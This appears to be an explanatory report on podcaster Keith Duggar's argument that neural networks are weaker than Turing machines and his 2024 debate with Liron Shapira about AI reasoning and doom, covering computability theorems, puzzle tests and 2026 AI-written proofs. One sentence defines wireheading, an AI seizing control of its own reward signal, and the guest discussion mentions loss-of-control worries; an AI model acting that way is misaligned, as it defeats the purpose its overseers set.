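# Keith Duggar's skepticism about AI reasoning and AI doom

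## Keith Duggar and Machine Learning Street Talk

Keith Duggar co-hosts Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), a technical podcast about artificial intelligence that began in April 2020. He argues that neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, are a weaker class of computer than a Turing machine (an idealized computer with unlimited memory), and he doubts that they reason. In October 2024 he defended these views on Doom Debates, the podcast on which Liron Shapira argues that advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction. The term "skeptic", usually applied to people with his views on neural networks, only partly fits Duggar. Shapira titled their episode "Dr. Keith Duggar has a high P(doom)?!", where P(doom) means a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe.

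Most of the dispute concerns large language models. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to build up an answer. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that MLST discussed for much of its first year, had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its context window, the most text it could take in at once, was 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words. In June 2020, the hosts of Machine Learning Street Talk explained how this limit affected users. To have GPT-3 judge whether a Yelp review was favorable, a user would put a few worked examples into the input, and these had to fit in the window along with the new review.

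In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. These steps go into the context window, which the model can then use as scratch paper. OpenAI built o1, released in September 2024, around long chains of thought, and o1 prompted Duggar's argument with Shapira.

P(doom) is a looser notion than the others, because a percentage alone doesn't specify which outcome or date the speaker has in mind. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira put his own figure at around 50% and that of Hanson, an economist, below 1%. Doom Debates' *Sitemap* (2024) lists a debate with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy under a title that sets 50% against 99.999%. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but some probably comes from people answering different questions, such as the chance of extinction by 2040 or the chance that humans ever lose control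 of their future.

### From guest to host

Duggar's colleagues say little about his background. In their current description of Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), they introduce him as "MIT Doctor of Philosophy Keith Duggar", without giving his field, year or thesis title. The podcast directory Chartable lists his appearance on another show, where he talked about fairness and intelligence, and also gives only MLST as his affiliation.

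Tim Scarfe, Connor Shorten and Yannic Kilcher introduced themselves in the first episode of MLST, on April 24, 2020, as three YouTubers starting a channel together. Duggar, who was not a founder, came on as one of four special guests to discuss open-ended algorithms, which generate their own problems and then learn to solve them. His next credit is from September 7, when he, Scarfe and Kilcher talked about a British exam-grading fiasco, GPT-3 and the nature of intelligence. Of the twenty-one episodes MLST released between that day and the end of the year, fourteen list him as a speaker. On September 16, he and Scarfe, with no guest, discussed whether neural networks reason at all, along with articles by Gary Marcus and Walid Saba, two persistent critics of deep learning.

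Episode #029, from November 8, 2020, gives the broadest early view of the hosts' interests. Duggar, Scarfe and Kilcher talked for 1 hour 50 minutes with Connor Leahy, a machine learning engineer and the founder of the open research group EleutherAI. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's published chapter times, they spent three minutes on doctoral study and about twenty on markets, covering quantitative traders, the risk of rare large losses, and whether anyone can predict stock prices. The first markets chapter is titled "From academia to wall street". This is weak evidence that Duggar worked in finance, because four people were talking and the notes do not link the move to any of them.

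The four then discussed GPT-3 and its implications for about 48 minutes. The first chapter of that discussion is titled "GPT-3, we have changed our minds", but the title doesn't make clear who changed their minds or in which direction. They later discussed wireheading (a system seizing control of its own reward signal instead of doing what the reward was for), utilitarian philosophy and whether the universe is infinite. These topics are weak evidence of the speakers' opinions, but the episode does show that Duggar was discussing AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people want from it, four years before he debated Shapira.

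Leahy's opinions from that month are much clearer. A week earlier, in an episode without Duggar, he had told the other hosts that alignment is "philosophy with a deadline", that AI "will go wrong by default" and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, was near. Duggar continued to appear regularly on the show with Leahy, one of the more alarmed people in the field. They were both on the panel that interviewed the neuroscientist Karl Friston in December 2020, and in September 2021 they were the only panelists for Jeff Hawkins, who has his own theory of how the brain produces intelligence. Duggar also heard the opposite case at length on December 20, 2020, when he was on the panel for Eray Özkural, an AI researcher who accused Nick Bostrom, Max Tegmark and Eliezer Yudkowsky, all prominent writers on AI risk, of "doomsday fear-mongering" that captured research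 money.

### The exchange of autumn 2024

In September 2024 Scarfe and Duggar posted a video on whether o1 can reason. They drew on computability theory, which deals with what a machine can compute at all, and complexity theory, which deals with how much time and memory a computation takes. Shapira responded on September 18 with a Doom Debates episode lasting 2 hours 7 minutes. In his notes he called the video interesting and added that it was there "FOR ME TO DISAGREE WITH!!!"

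On September 25 he returned to the subject for about a quarter of an hour, near the start of an episode on his Twitter quarrels. He mostly discussed whether a language model is a Turing machine or only a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. He also brought up double crux, a technique in which each side looks for the claim that would change its mind if it were false.

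Duggar then agreed to a debate, which Shapira published on October 8 and which runs 2 hours 11 minutes. Shapira thanked him for coming "into the lion's den" instead of ignoring or blocking him. After discussing Duggar's background and his P(doom), the two spend most of the first hour on computation and most of the second on whether AI could take over and what it would want.

Where these recordings overlap, the October debate is the better guide to Duggar's views. The o1 video has two hosts, and Shapira's September 18 reply is to both of them, so a claim Shapira attacks there may well be Scarfe's. In the debate, Duggar answers for himself, under questioning from someone who disagrees with him.

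According to the Doom Debates episode list, Shapira recorded another reaction to an MLST episode before the end of 2024. The guest on that episode was Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who argues that language models cannot plan on their own.

### Duggar's influence on the show

A listener who discovered MLST through the o1 video could easily take it for a skeptics' podcast and assume that Duggar was the reason. The show's descriptions of itself give some support to the idea that he once had the standing to set its tone. In an undated description that is probably the oldest, Kilcher, Scarfe and Duggar all manage the channel. It must have been written after the first episodes because it includes Duggar, and Kilcher's equal billing suggests that it came before a second version, in which Scarfe and Duggar run the show and Kilcher makes "regular appearances". The second version appears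 above a list of episodes that ends in June 2022. In the current version, Scarfe runs MLST alone and Duggar makes regular appearances.

It is unclear when the last change happened. *Machine Learning Street Talk appearance* (Vaidyanathan, 2023), a notice on a University of Waterloo lab's website, already described MLST as a podcast by Scarfe, but the lab was announcing a colleague's interview and had no particular reason to get the credits right.

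The show's language about hype got stronger as Duggar's billing shrank. The oldest description promised interviews with research paper authors and didn't mention hype. In the version that billed Duggar as joint head, the hosts said they would avoid hype "where possible". Now, with Duggar billed as a regular, they offer AI "with the hype surgically removed". This is publicity copy, so I wouldn't give it much weight, but it counts against the idea that the skepticism depended on his position.

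The order of events is stronger evidence against the idea. On June 6, 2020, three months before Duggar joined the panel, Scarfe, Kilcher and Shorten discussed whether GPT-3 reasons. Two weeks later MLST covered François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which argues that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can achieve it with enough training data. Duggar has no credit on either episode. The warmest praise for a skeptic in the early notes also seems to be Scarfe's. Whoever introduced Chollet in April 2021 wrote in the first person of "a clarity of thought that I've never seen in any other human being", and the entry ends with a pointer to "Tim's" notes.

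There is some evidence on the other side. In July 2021 Duggar and Scarfe moderated a panel with Saba and two other researchers, and the announcement stated flatly that progress in conversational agents, language understanding and self-driving cars "has not lived up to the promise" of data-driven methods. OpenAI released ChatGPT sixteen months later. Duggar and Scarfe share responsibility for the announcement's framing.

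The guests are a further check. The hundred episodes that Machine Learning Street Talk released between October 2024 and early November 2026 include well-known doubters of current AI and well-known worriers about future AI:

| Guest | Leaning | Episodes | Total running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| François Chollet | doubts that scale alone yields intelligence | 4 | 5 h 48 min |
| Subbarao Kambhampati | doubts that language models plan | 1 | 1 h 32 min |
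| Adam Becker | doubts Silicon Valley's forecasts | 1 | 1 h 18 min |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | expects extinction | 1 | 4 h 18 min |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | warns of loss of control | 2 | 3 h 36 min |
| Yoshua Bengio | warns of AI agents with their own goals | 1 | 1 h 41 min |
| Connor Leahy | expects catastrophe by default | 1 | 1 h 37 min |

Guests who worry about AI doom got about eleven hours, compared with about eight and a half for those who doubt it. Yudkowsky's conversation with the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram is the longest of the hundred episodes. The margin means little, because several of these guests shared their time with others and most of the hundred episodes belong in neither group. Still, the hours show that MLST does not give a platform only to skeptics. Six days after the Yudkowsky episode, the hosts released one with Nora Belrose, an interpretability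 researcher who disputes the case for doom, and praised her "fascinating breakdown of why it doesn't add up".

Gary Marcus is harder to classify. He has criticized deep learning for years, but in June 2025 he joined Kokotajlo and Dan Hendrycks, another researcher worried about catastrophe, for an episode on "red lines" on the way to human-level AI. Someone can doubt what present systems can do and still fear what later ones will do, so a skeptical host, or a show that airs a lot of skepticism, could still give that fear a serious hearing.

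None of this isolates Duggar's influence. A guest list doesn't show who invited the guests, who asked the questions or how hard anyone pushed, and Scarfe conducted some interviews alone, such as one with the mathematician Lancelot Da Costa in November 2023. Measuring Duggar's influence would require comparing the questioning in recordings with and without him.

There is more evidence for the narrower claim that Duggar helped bring the theory of computation into the show's discussions. None of the episode notes from before September 2020 list it as a topic. On September 22, two weeks after he joined the panel, he discussed it with Scarfe and Alex Stenlake, along with intelligence and the intelligence explosion. Four years later, he and Scarfe used the theory to judge o1.

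## The argument that neural networks are not Turing machines

A finite automaton is a machine whose only memory is its current state. It has a fixed list of states and reads its input one symbol at a time, following rules that determine the next state from the current state and the symbol it reads. A turnstile is a finite automaton with two states, locked and unlocked. A Turing machine also has a fixed list of states and rules, called its finite control, plus an unlimited tape divided into cells. At each step it reads the symbol in one cell, and its rules determine what to write there, whether to move one cell left or right, and which state to enter next.

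Lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame list several tasks that no finite automaton can do, such as checking whether a string has at least as many a's as b's. Suppose an automaton has 1,000 states and is tested on strings of a's of every length from 0 to 1,000. There are 1,001 of these strings, so at least two must leave the automaton in the same state, say those with 300 and 700 a's. If 700 b's are then added to each, the automaton should reject the first string and accept the second, but it can't tell them apart, so it gets one of them wrong. The same argument works for any fixed number of states.

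A Turing machine can go back and forth along the tape, crossing out one a and one b on each pass, until one letter runs out. The same short set of rules works for input of any length.

With enough states, though, a finite automaton can keep the score in a 64-bit counter, which lasts for about nine billion billion letters. At a billion letters per second, the counter would overflow after nearly three centuries. The automaton can therefore handle every length that will ever come up, though not every possible length, and much of the disagreement between Duggar and his critics is about how much that difference matters.

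A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, given enough time and memory. Ordinary programming languages are Turing-complete, even though every computer that runs them has finite memory.

### The steps of the argument

Duggar's argument can be reconstructed as follows:

1. A Turing machine's memory can grow without limit.
2. A trained neural network has fixed weights, fixed numerical precision and a fixed context window.
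3. So the network has finitely many states, like a finite automaton.
4. So some problems defeat it beyond a certain size.
5. This limits what AI can do in practice.

The best source for checking this wording is Machine Learning Street Talk's *Pedro Domingos* (2025), an interview with a University of Washington computer scientist about his new programming language, Tensor Logic. The transcript numbers the speakers instead of naming them. The speaker who presses Domingos at length on Turing machines is probably Duggar, since the other two seem to be Domingos and Scarfe. The quotations from that interview are Duggar's only if this identification is right.

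Duggar's premise is that a Turing machine is "a finite control with an unbounded read write external memory". The important point for him is that a machine that runs out of memory can report this, and the user can supply more and "hit continue" without reprogramming anything. He says a traditional transformer, the design behind most language models, has to go "back to the training board" to get a larger context.

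Duggar also addresses precision. Domingos had cited a 1995 construction by Hava Siegelmann, who proved with Eduardo Sontag that a recurrent network, one that feeds its own state back into itself, can simulate a Turing machine. The network stores the tape in the digits of a single number. Each new symbol takes up another digit, so the network needs numbers of unlimited precision. If each symbol takes two bits, a 32-bit number is full after 16 symbols. Duggar calls the construction a toy and points out that graphics chips do a different kind of arithmetic. Domingos agrees that it has "no practical significance" and says he cited it only because it let him make his point in one sentence.

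This report adds the claim about finitely many states from standard theory. In the 1950s, Stephen Kleene proved that networks of simple on-off neurons have exactly the power of finite automata. Duggar comes close to the claim about problem size when he describes a recurring argument with his critics. They tell him a model that can't multiply 100-digit numbers just needs more context, and he answers that it would need retraining.

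The practical conclusion is much less documented. Duggar and Scarfe recorded a follow-up on October 11, 2024, three days after the Shapira debate came out. Machine Learning Street Talk's summary lists "the implications of these limitations for AI capabilities" among their topics but doesn't describe any of the implications.

### Why a laptop is also a finite automaton

A model with fixed weights computes its next-token probabilities from the text in its context window, so for this purpose the text is its state. With a window of 128,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 100,000^128,000 possible full contexts, or 10^640,000. One megabyte of computer memory, about 8.4 million bits, has about 10^2,525,000 states, and a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 10^41,000,000,000. All of these numbers are finite, so if having finitely many states were a serious handicap, every computer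 ever built would have it.

Domingos objects that the only difference between the two kinds of machine is the infinite tape, and "in the real world there is no infinite ...". When Scarfe asks how a system with fixed-size tensors (arrays of numbers) could compute the digits of pi, Domingos answers that, like any real computer, it would eventually run out of memory, and the user would settle for the digits computed so far.

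Duggar's point about retraining is a better argument than counting states, because it distinguishes a laptop from a language model. A laptop's owner can plug in another drive and keep running the same program. The question is then whether a trained network can also use more memory without retraining.

GPT-3's window could not be extended without further training, because OpenAI had trained a separate vector for each of its 2,048 positions and position 2,049 had none. Many later models encode position by rotating each token's vector through an angle. This rule can be applied to any position, but models tend to do badly at positions that were absent from their training. Shouyuan Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation*, rescaled the new positions to fit the old range. They extended a 2,048-token window to 32,768 tokens with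 at most 1,000 steps of further training, a tiny fraction of the original run. Hongye Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Maybe LongLM*, lengthened windows with no further training. So Duggar was right about the older design, but he overstates how much retraining newer ones need.

### What the theorems assume

Theorists have proved that transformers are Turing-complete under some assumptions about precision, context and intermediate steps, and that they are not under others.

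In *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019), Pérez, Marinković and Barceló proved that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine. Their network writes one output for each step of the machine, recording the new state, the symbol written and the direction of movement. The history of outputs replaces the tape. To read the current cell, the network uses attention, the operation by which a transformer looks up earlier positions, to find what the machine wrote when it last visited that cell. The proof requires unlimited intermediate steps and unlimited numerical precision, and no real model has either.

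*On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Nowak, Svete, Butoi and colleagues, 2024) compares language models with machines that make random choices, because language models assign probabilities to strings. Recurrent models with fixed precision are only as powerful as probabilistic finite automata, even with a chain of thought. When precision can grow, both recurrent models and transformers can match probabilistic Turing machines. This supports Duggar's complaint about infinite-precision proofs, at least for recurrent networks.

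A transformer can also keep information in its context. In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Qian Li and Yuyi Wang (2025) proved that a transformer with fixed precision and a fixed number of parameters can still simulate any Turing machine if its context window can grow. They also proved that a window of a given length gives it about the power of a Turing machine with a tape of that length. This result is the most serious problem for Duggar's argument, because in theory someone could lengthen the window of such a network and "hit continue". The simulation would be slow, since each step of the machine can require writing out a whole window's worth of tokens.

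These proofs establish that suitable weights exist, but a developer still has to find them by training. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss, Grau-Moya and colleagues tested what training finds. They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks, using strings of up to 40 symbols, and then tested them on strings of up to 500. Transformers generally failed on the longer strings when a task was beyond a finite automaton, and they failed on some easier tasks too. LSTMs, an older recurrent design, learned to count. Only networks with an attached stack or tape handled the harder tasks. The transformers had to answer without writing out intermediate steps, so the experiment is weak evidence about models like o1.

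Later results are more mixed. Huang, Yang, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. The models did well at deciding which of two symbols was in the majority, which is essentially the a's-and-b's task. Attention suits this task because it computes averages. If each a counts as +1 and each b as −1, the sign of the average gives the answer. With fixed precision, however, rounding will hide a lead of one letter if the string is long enough. The same models failed on parity, which means deciding whether the number of 1s is odd or even, although a finite automaton can do this with two states. Because a transformer can do better than a small automaton on one task and worse on another, the label "finite automaton" is a poor guide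 to which tasks a trained model will fail.

Domingos ends up close to this position. He thinks Turing-completeness is a distraction, but he complains that many transformers can't learn addition from tiny examples and then apply it to numbers of any length, as children do in elementary school. This is probably the strongest version of Duggar's worry, because it doesn't depend on infinity and researchers can test it.

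### Megabytes, Terence Tao and factoring

Shapira and Duggar argued about much of this in October 2024. According to Doom Debates' notes, Shapira conceded a point at 19:09, five minutes after they began discussing whether language models are Turing machines. The notes list the questions that followed, but not the point he conceded or either man's answers.

The next question was whether anyone needs more than a megabyte of context. A megabyte of plain English is about 180,000 words, the length of a long novel. Duggar's reply to Domingos about retraining applies here too, since any fixed allowance runs out and what matters is what happens then. But his own example, multiplying two 100-digit numbers, fits easily. The school method takes 10,000 single-digit multiplications and about 10,000 digits of written work, a small part of a megabyte, so lack of space is unlikely to be why a model gets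 the answer wrong. Other jobs do need more than a megabyte, such as searching a large company's email archive.

They then asked whether the mathematician Terence Tao is a Turing machine. Turing justified his definitions by the fact that "the human memory is necessarily limited". *Turing on Computation, Memory and Behavior* argues that if the tape stands for human memory, it is odd that the tape is the only part of the machine without a limit. The natural solution is to treat the person as the finite control and the tape as paper. On that reading, Tao's brain alone is no more a Turing machine than a language model is, but Tao with an endless supply of paper is effectively one. Duggar could fairly answer that Tao doesn't need retraining to use more paper, but that answer works only if a language model can't use more paper in the same way.

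Factoring took up the longest stretch of this part of the debate, about fifteen minutes. The simplest method is trial division, which means dividing the number by 2, 3, 5 and so on until a prime goes in exactly. A twelve-digit number may require trying all 78,498 primes below a million. A model that has to answer without written steps uses the same number of layers however hard the problem is, so it will do badly on large numbers. Writing out all those divisions at 20 tokens each would take about 1.6 million tokens, far more than a 128,000-token window holds. But the model can discard earlier steps, because the method needs only the number and the current divisor.

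Accuracy is the harder problem. A solver that gets 99.99% of its divisions right has about a 0.04% chance of getting all 78,498 right. This applies to people and models alike, and it has nothing to do with the infinite tape. Factoring is therefore a poor test of whether a solver is a Turing machine, though it is a good test of whether the solver can carry out a long procedure reliably.

The last question in this group was about training language models with "Turing-complete feedback". The usual training method, gradient descent, works out how a small change in each weight would change the error. This suits smooth functions but is awkward for programs with loops, where a small change may have no effect or may make the program run forever. Turing proved that no general method can tell in advance which programs will stop. Developers can avoid much of the difficulty with reinforcement learning.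 They let the model try, run its answer under a time limit, and reinforce whatever worked, so the feedback comes from a full computer. The trained network still has a fixed size, so it stays in the same class of machine, but this training can teach it procedures that it wouldn't learn from predicting text.

### Models with files and tools

Duggar limits his claim to "classic" autoregressive transformers, which add one token at a time within a fixed window. He tells Domingos that a paper describes how to extend them to become Turing-complete. He probably means *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), by Dale Schuurmans, Hanjun Dai and Francesco Zanini, which appears to be in the episode's reference list on the podcast directory brapodd.se.

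Schuurmans had already shown how to do this with an external memory. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models Are Computationally Universal* (2023), he agreed that a deterministic language model with a bounded input is equivalent to a finite automaton. He then connected an existing Google model to a simple read-write memory. With a fixed set of prompts and no change to the weights, the combination simulated a universal Turing machine, which can simulate any other Turing machine.

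The system in the 2024 paper has no separate store. The model's window slides along a text that can be far longer than the window, and the model adds new tokens to the end of the text, where the window reaches them later. The text works as a queue, and a queue of unlimited length is enough for universal computation. Schuurmans and colleagues wrote 2,027 rules for such a system and found a single prompt that got Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply every rule correctly.

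Both papers support Duggar's claim about the network by itself but undercut the practical conclusion. The weights stay fixed while the memory grows, which he says a Turing machine can do and a transformer can't. The model also doesn't need to be good at arithmetic if it can write a program and have a computer run it.

Factoring shows how much this matters. In 2020 Fabrice Boudot and colleagues factored RSA-250, an 829-bit product of two large primes that RSA Laboratories had published as a test for codebreakers. They used the open-source program CADO-NFS and roughly 2,700 core-years of computing, equivalent to one processor core running for 2,700 years.

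Duggar is right on the narrow point that no language model could do that much arithmetic by writing it out in its context window. But a model that can run programs could, in principle, start CADO-NFS on a large enough cluster and read the factors from a file when the program finished. In such a system, the network acts as the finite control, which chooses the next step, and extra disk space wouldn't correct a bad choice.

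## Whether language models reason

A system that can run programs still has to choose which one to run, and choosing well is close to what most people mean by reasoning. Duggar and Scarfe discussed reasoning in their September 2024 video on o1. The video has a chapter of about eight minutes titled "What is Reasoning?", but MLST's notes include no definition from either host. The notes attribute the criticism of claims about AI reasoning and the emphasis on human oversight to both men together.

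People who ask whether a model reasons may be asking whether its answer is right, whether its method also works on new cases, or whether that method should be called reasoning. A guest on Machine Learning Street Talk's *Making deep learning perform real algorithms with Category Theory* (2025), probably the mathematician Andrew Dudzik, gave an example that helps separate these questions. He said that ChatGPT correctly answers with a one followed by zeros when asked to add a row of eights to a row of ones ending in a two, such as 8,888 + 1,112. Changing one eight to a seven stops the carrying at that digit, so 8,788 + 1,112 is 9,900. With long numbers of this kind, he said, ChatGPT either produces nonsense or still answers with a one followed by zeros.

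The first answer is right, but the method doesn't generalize. Another speaker thought a model could learn addition properly and still make occasional mistakes, as people do when they forget to carry. The episode's credits don't list Duggar. Testing more sums won't settle whether a shortcut that works on some of them counts as reasoning, because that depends on how "reasoning" is defined.

### The pillar puzzle

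The hosts spent twenty minutes of the o1 video testing o1-preview, the first public version of the model, on a logic puzzle. Doom Debates links to the first minute of that test for "Keith's fun brain teaser that LLMs can't solve yet", a puzzle about a pillar with four holes. So o1-preview presumably failed, but neither podcast's notes include the puzzle's exact wording, the model's answer or what Duggar concluded from it.

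The description fits a puzzle that Martin Gardner popularized in *Scientific American* in 1979, usually told with four glasses on a turntable. If Duggar's version has the usual rules, each hole hides a switch that is either up or down. On each turn the player reaches into any two holes, feels the switches and sets them either way. A signal sounds if all four now match. Otherwise the pillar spins and stops in a position the player can't track. The player needs a procedure that is certain to work from any starting arrangement, and five turns are enough:

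| Turn | Holes | What the player does | Arrangement if no signal sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opposite | Sets both up | At least two opposite switches are up |
| 2 | Neighboring | Sets both up | Three up, one down |
| 3 | Opposite | If one is down, sets it up; if both are up, sets one down | Two neighbors up, two neighbors down |
| 4 | Neighboring | Flips both | Up and down alternate |
| 5 | Opposite | Flips both | None: the signal always sounds |

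These moves are easiest to understand by working backward. When up and down alternate around the pillar, opposite switches match, so flipping either opposite pair makes all four the same. Choosing neighboring holes would not help here, because the two untouched switches would still be one up and one down.

One turn earlier, the two up switches are side by side, so each opposite pair is mixed. A player who reaches into opposite holes can't finish on that turn, because the other two switches still differ. A player who reaches into neighboring holes finds either a matching pair or a mixed pair. Flipping both switches finishes the puzzle if they match and produces the alternating arrangement if they don't.

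With three switches up and one down, the player again needs opposite holes. If the down switch is in one of them, the player flips it up and is done. If both switches are up, the player sets either one down, and the two down switches are then next to each other. With neighboring holes, the player couldn't tell whether the two down switches were next to each other or opposite, and might need an extra turn.

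The first two turns leave three switches up from any start. Every neighboring pair includes exactly one switch from each opposite pair, so turn 2 adds one new up switch to the two from turn 1. The two turns also work in reverse order.

Solving the puzzle takes very little memory. Ignoring rotation, an unfinished pillar has only four possible arrangements: one switch up, one switch down, two neighbors up, or two opposite switches up. The solver has to track which of the four are still possible, and there are only 15 combinations. A finite automaton could do this easily, so a model's failure on the puzzle does not support Duggar's argument about Turing machines. It is better evidence that the model had trouble following several possibilities through a rotation.

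Gardner's solution has been in print for decades, so a correct answer from a later model would be weak evidence of reasoning. There seems to be no dated, published test of a later model on Duggar's version. A more informative test would change the rules so that the old solution was wrong. For example, if the holes had windows, the player could see all four switches and finish in one turn by flipping the one or two that differed from the rest. A model that still recited the five turns would be relying on memory.

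One puzzle is also a small sample. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* reported that o1-preview solved every one of its author's text-based reasoning puzzles. In *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, Davis (2024) gave the model 105 original problems that he and the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson had used to test GPT-4 a year earlier. It did much better than GPT-4 but still made many errors, often on spatial reasoning problems. In *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) found that o1-preview was good at following constraints and checking its own work but generalized poorly in spatially complex tasks. The pillar puzzle is partly spatial, so Duggar may have found a real weakness that was not typical of the model's performance on puzzles.

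Terence Tao took a middle position, comparing work with o1 to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student" in remarks that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reposted. With many hints, o1 could reach a correct, well-written solution, but it didn't come up with the key ideas on its own.

### Shapira's objections

Shapira spent more than forty minutes of his September 18 episode on chapters about reasoning, and he and Duggar spent three minutes of their debate on what the pillar puzzle illustrates. The published notes for these episodes list the topics but not the objections or replies. The only clue is in the notes for September 25, where Shapira links to an essay on the problem with arguing "by definition", that is, trying to settle a question of fact by appealing to what a word means. He may have had Duggar and Scarfe in mind, but he discussed several other quarrels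 in the same episode.

The objection would work against anyone who defined reasoning as requiring unlimited memory, since Tao without his endless paper would fail that standard too. But the pillar test doesn't depend on a definition. If a model can't solve a puzzle that people can solve, it has failed at something, whatever the ability is called. It is harder to say how much to conclude from that failure.

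### Edited puzzles

Later researchers tested directly whether models were recalling solutions. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) introduced "unpuzzles", well-known puzzles that people had edited until the answer was trivial. The originals included puzzles about a row of 100 lockers and about finding a counterfeit among 12 coins. Models that could solve the originals often gave the old solutions to the edited versions.

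The failure rate on such a collection exaggerates the problem, because the puzzle writers had instructions to try different edits until large models got each puzzle wrong. The experiment therefore shows that models sometimes recall an answer when they should work one out, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on versions of a problem that differed only in details such as the numbers. In the basic problem, Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the model has to work out how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, because Alice is also his sister. Accuracy varied widely between equally hard versions, even for early reasoning models such as o1-mini. A model with a general method for the problem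 shouldn't be so sensitive to the choice of numbers.

*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* draws a much larger conclusion from failures like these. It describes trying a sliding puzzle and other simple tasks on several models from early 2025, including Claude Sonnet 3.7, o3-mini and GPT-4.5. The essay accepts that the models would have no trouble after training on these tasks. But it argues that if all their other training didn't carry over to tasks this simple, it is doubtful that this kind of architecture can handle any novel reasoning. Arguing from the pillar puzzle to a lasting limit on language models requires roughly this kind of inference.

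### Apple's Tower of Hanoi experiment

The best-known dispute of this kind began in June 2025 with Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues. Mirzadeh had discussed an earlier paper on Machine Learning Street Talk that March. The Apple researchers tested models on four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces: Tower of Hanoi, checker jumping, river crossing and a block-stacking task. Ordinary language models matched or beat reasoning models on the easiest versions. Reasoning models did better on the medium ones, and both scored zero on the hardest.

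In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which works out to 2^n − 1. Seven disks take 127 moves and eight take 255.

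In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus noted that Claude solved the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi less than 80% of the time and almost never solved the eight-disk version. He called this "truly embarrassing", since Herbert Simon had solved the puzzle with AI in 1957. Mirzadeh told Marcus that the models did no better when the researchers gave them the algorithm to follow.

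Occasional errors don't fully explain these figures. If a model completes 127 moves without error 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it makes each move correctly about 99.82% of the time and should complete 255 moves about 64% of the time. The actual rate was much lower, so something else probably went wrong as the task got longer, such as the model losing its place or no longer listing every move.

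The replies to Apple were strongest on the larger puzzles. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, and at ten tokens a move the answer would fill about 330,000 tokens, five times the 64,000 the researchers allowed. Alex Lawsen pointed out that some of the river crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the researchers counted them as failures. But a list of moves for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens, so the output limit is a much weaker explanation for failures at that size.

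Other critics pointed out that a model can write a short program that prints the moves. It can therefore state the general method, even though the experiment shows that it can't reliably carry it out step by step. Willison thought the rebuttals were good enough that he didn't need to dig into the paper. Marcus collected them and found them unconvincing, though he agreed with one critic that the paper was "not news", because researchers already knew that these models generalize poorly.

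### The proofs of 2026

Those tests all used problems that people already knew how to solve. In autumn 2026, AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

On October 6 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). The result implies that, for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation methods is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can do it unless P = NP. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

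On November 23 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson covered in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The result concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can find the determinant of a large table quickly, in a number of steps that grows roughly as the cube of its width. The proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the width.

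All of these proofs have versions written for Lean, a program that checks every step against fixed rules of logic. This check settles whether the answers are right, as long as the statement Lean checked is the actual conjecture.

The proofs also settle part of the question about generalization. Nobody had proved these statements before, so the systems had no solution to recall. They also couldn't have found one by guessing and letting Lean reject the failures, because a proof with 1,000 steps and only ten options at each step would have 10^1,000 possible sequences. The systems must have been good at picking promising steps on unsolved problems. Two years earlier, Tao had found that o1 couldn't supply the key ideas itself. Failures on simple puzzles turned out to be a bad reason to doubt that this kind of system could do novel reasoning.

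A new proof is much weaker evidence about reliability. A system can prove a famous conjecture and still make mistakes on small variations of an easy problem, and we can't tell from a success how many attempts came before it. The proofs also don't show that o1-preview, the much weaker model Duggar tested in 2024, could reason, so he could have been right about it.

Whether the process counts as reasoning still depends on the definition. In the ordinary sense, working out a long chain of valid steps to a conclusion nobody had reached before is clearly reasoning. Someone who also requires unlimited memory or conscious understanding can still deny that the system reasons, but would need to explain what the system can't do without it.

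### Duggar's later statements

Duggar does not seem to have said publicly whether the proofs changed his mind. If he was the speaker who pressed Domingos on Turing machines in December 2025, he still held his view of neural networks' computational limits fourteen months after the debate with Shapira. But someone could hold that view and accept that language models reason.

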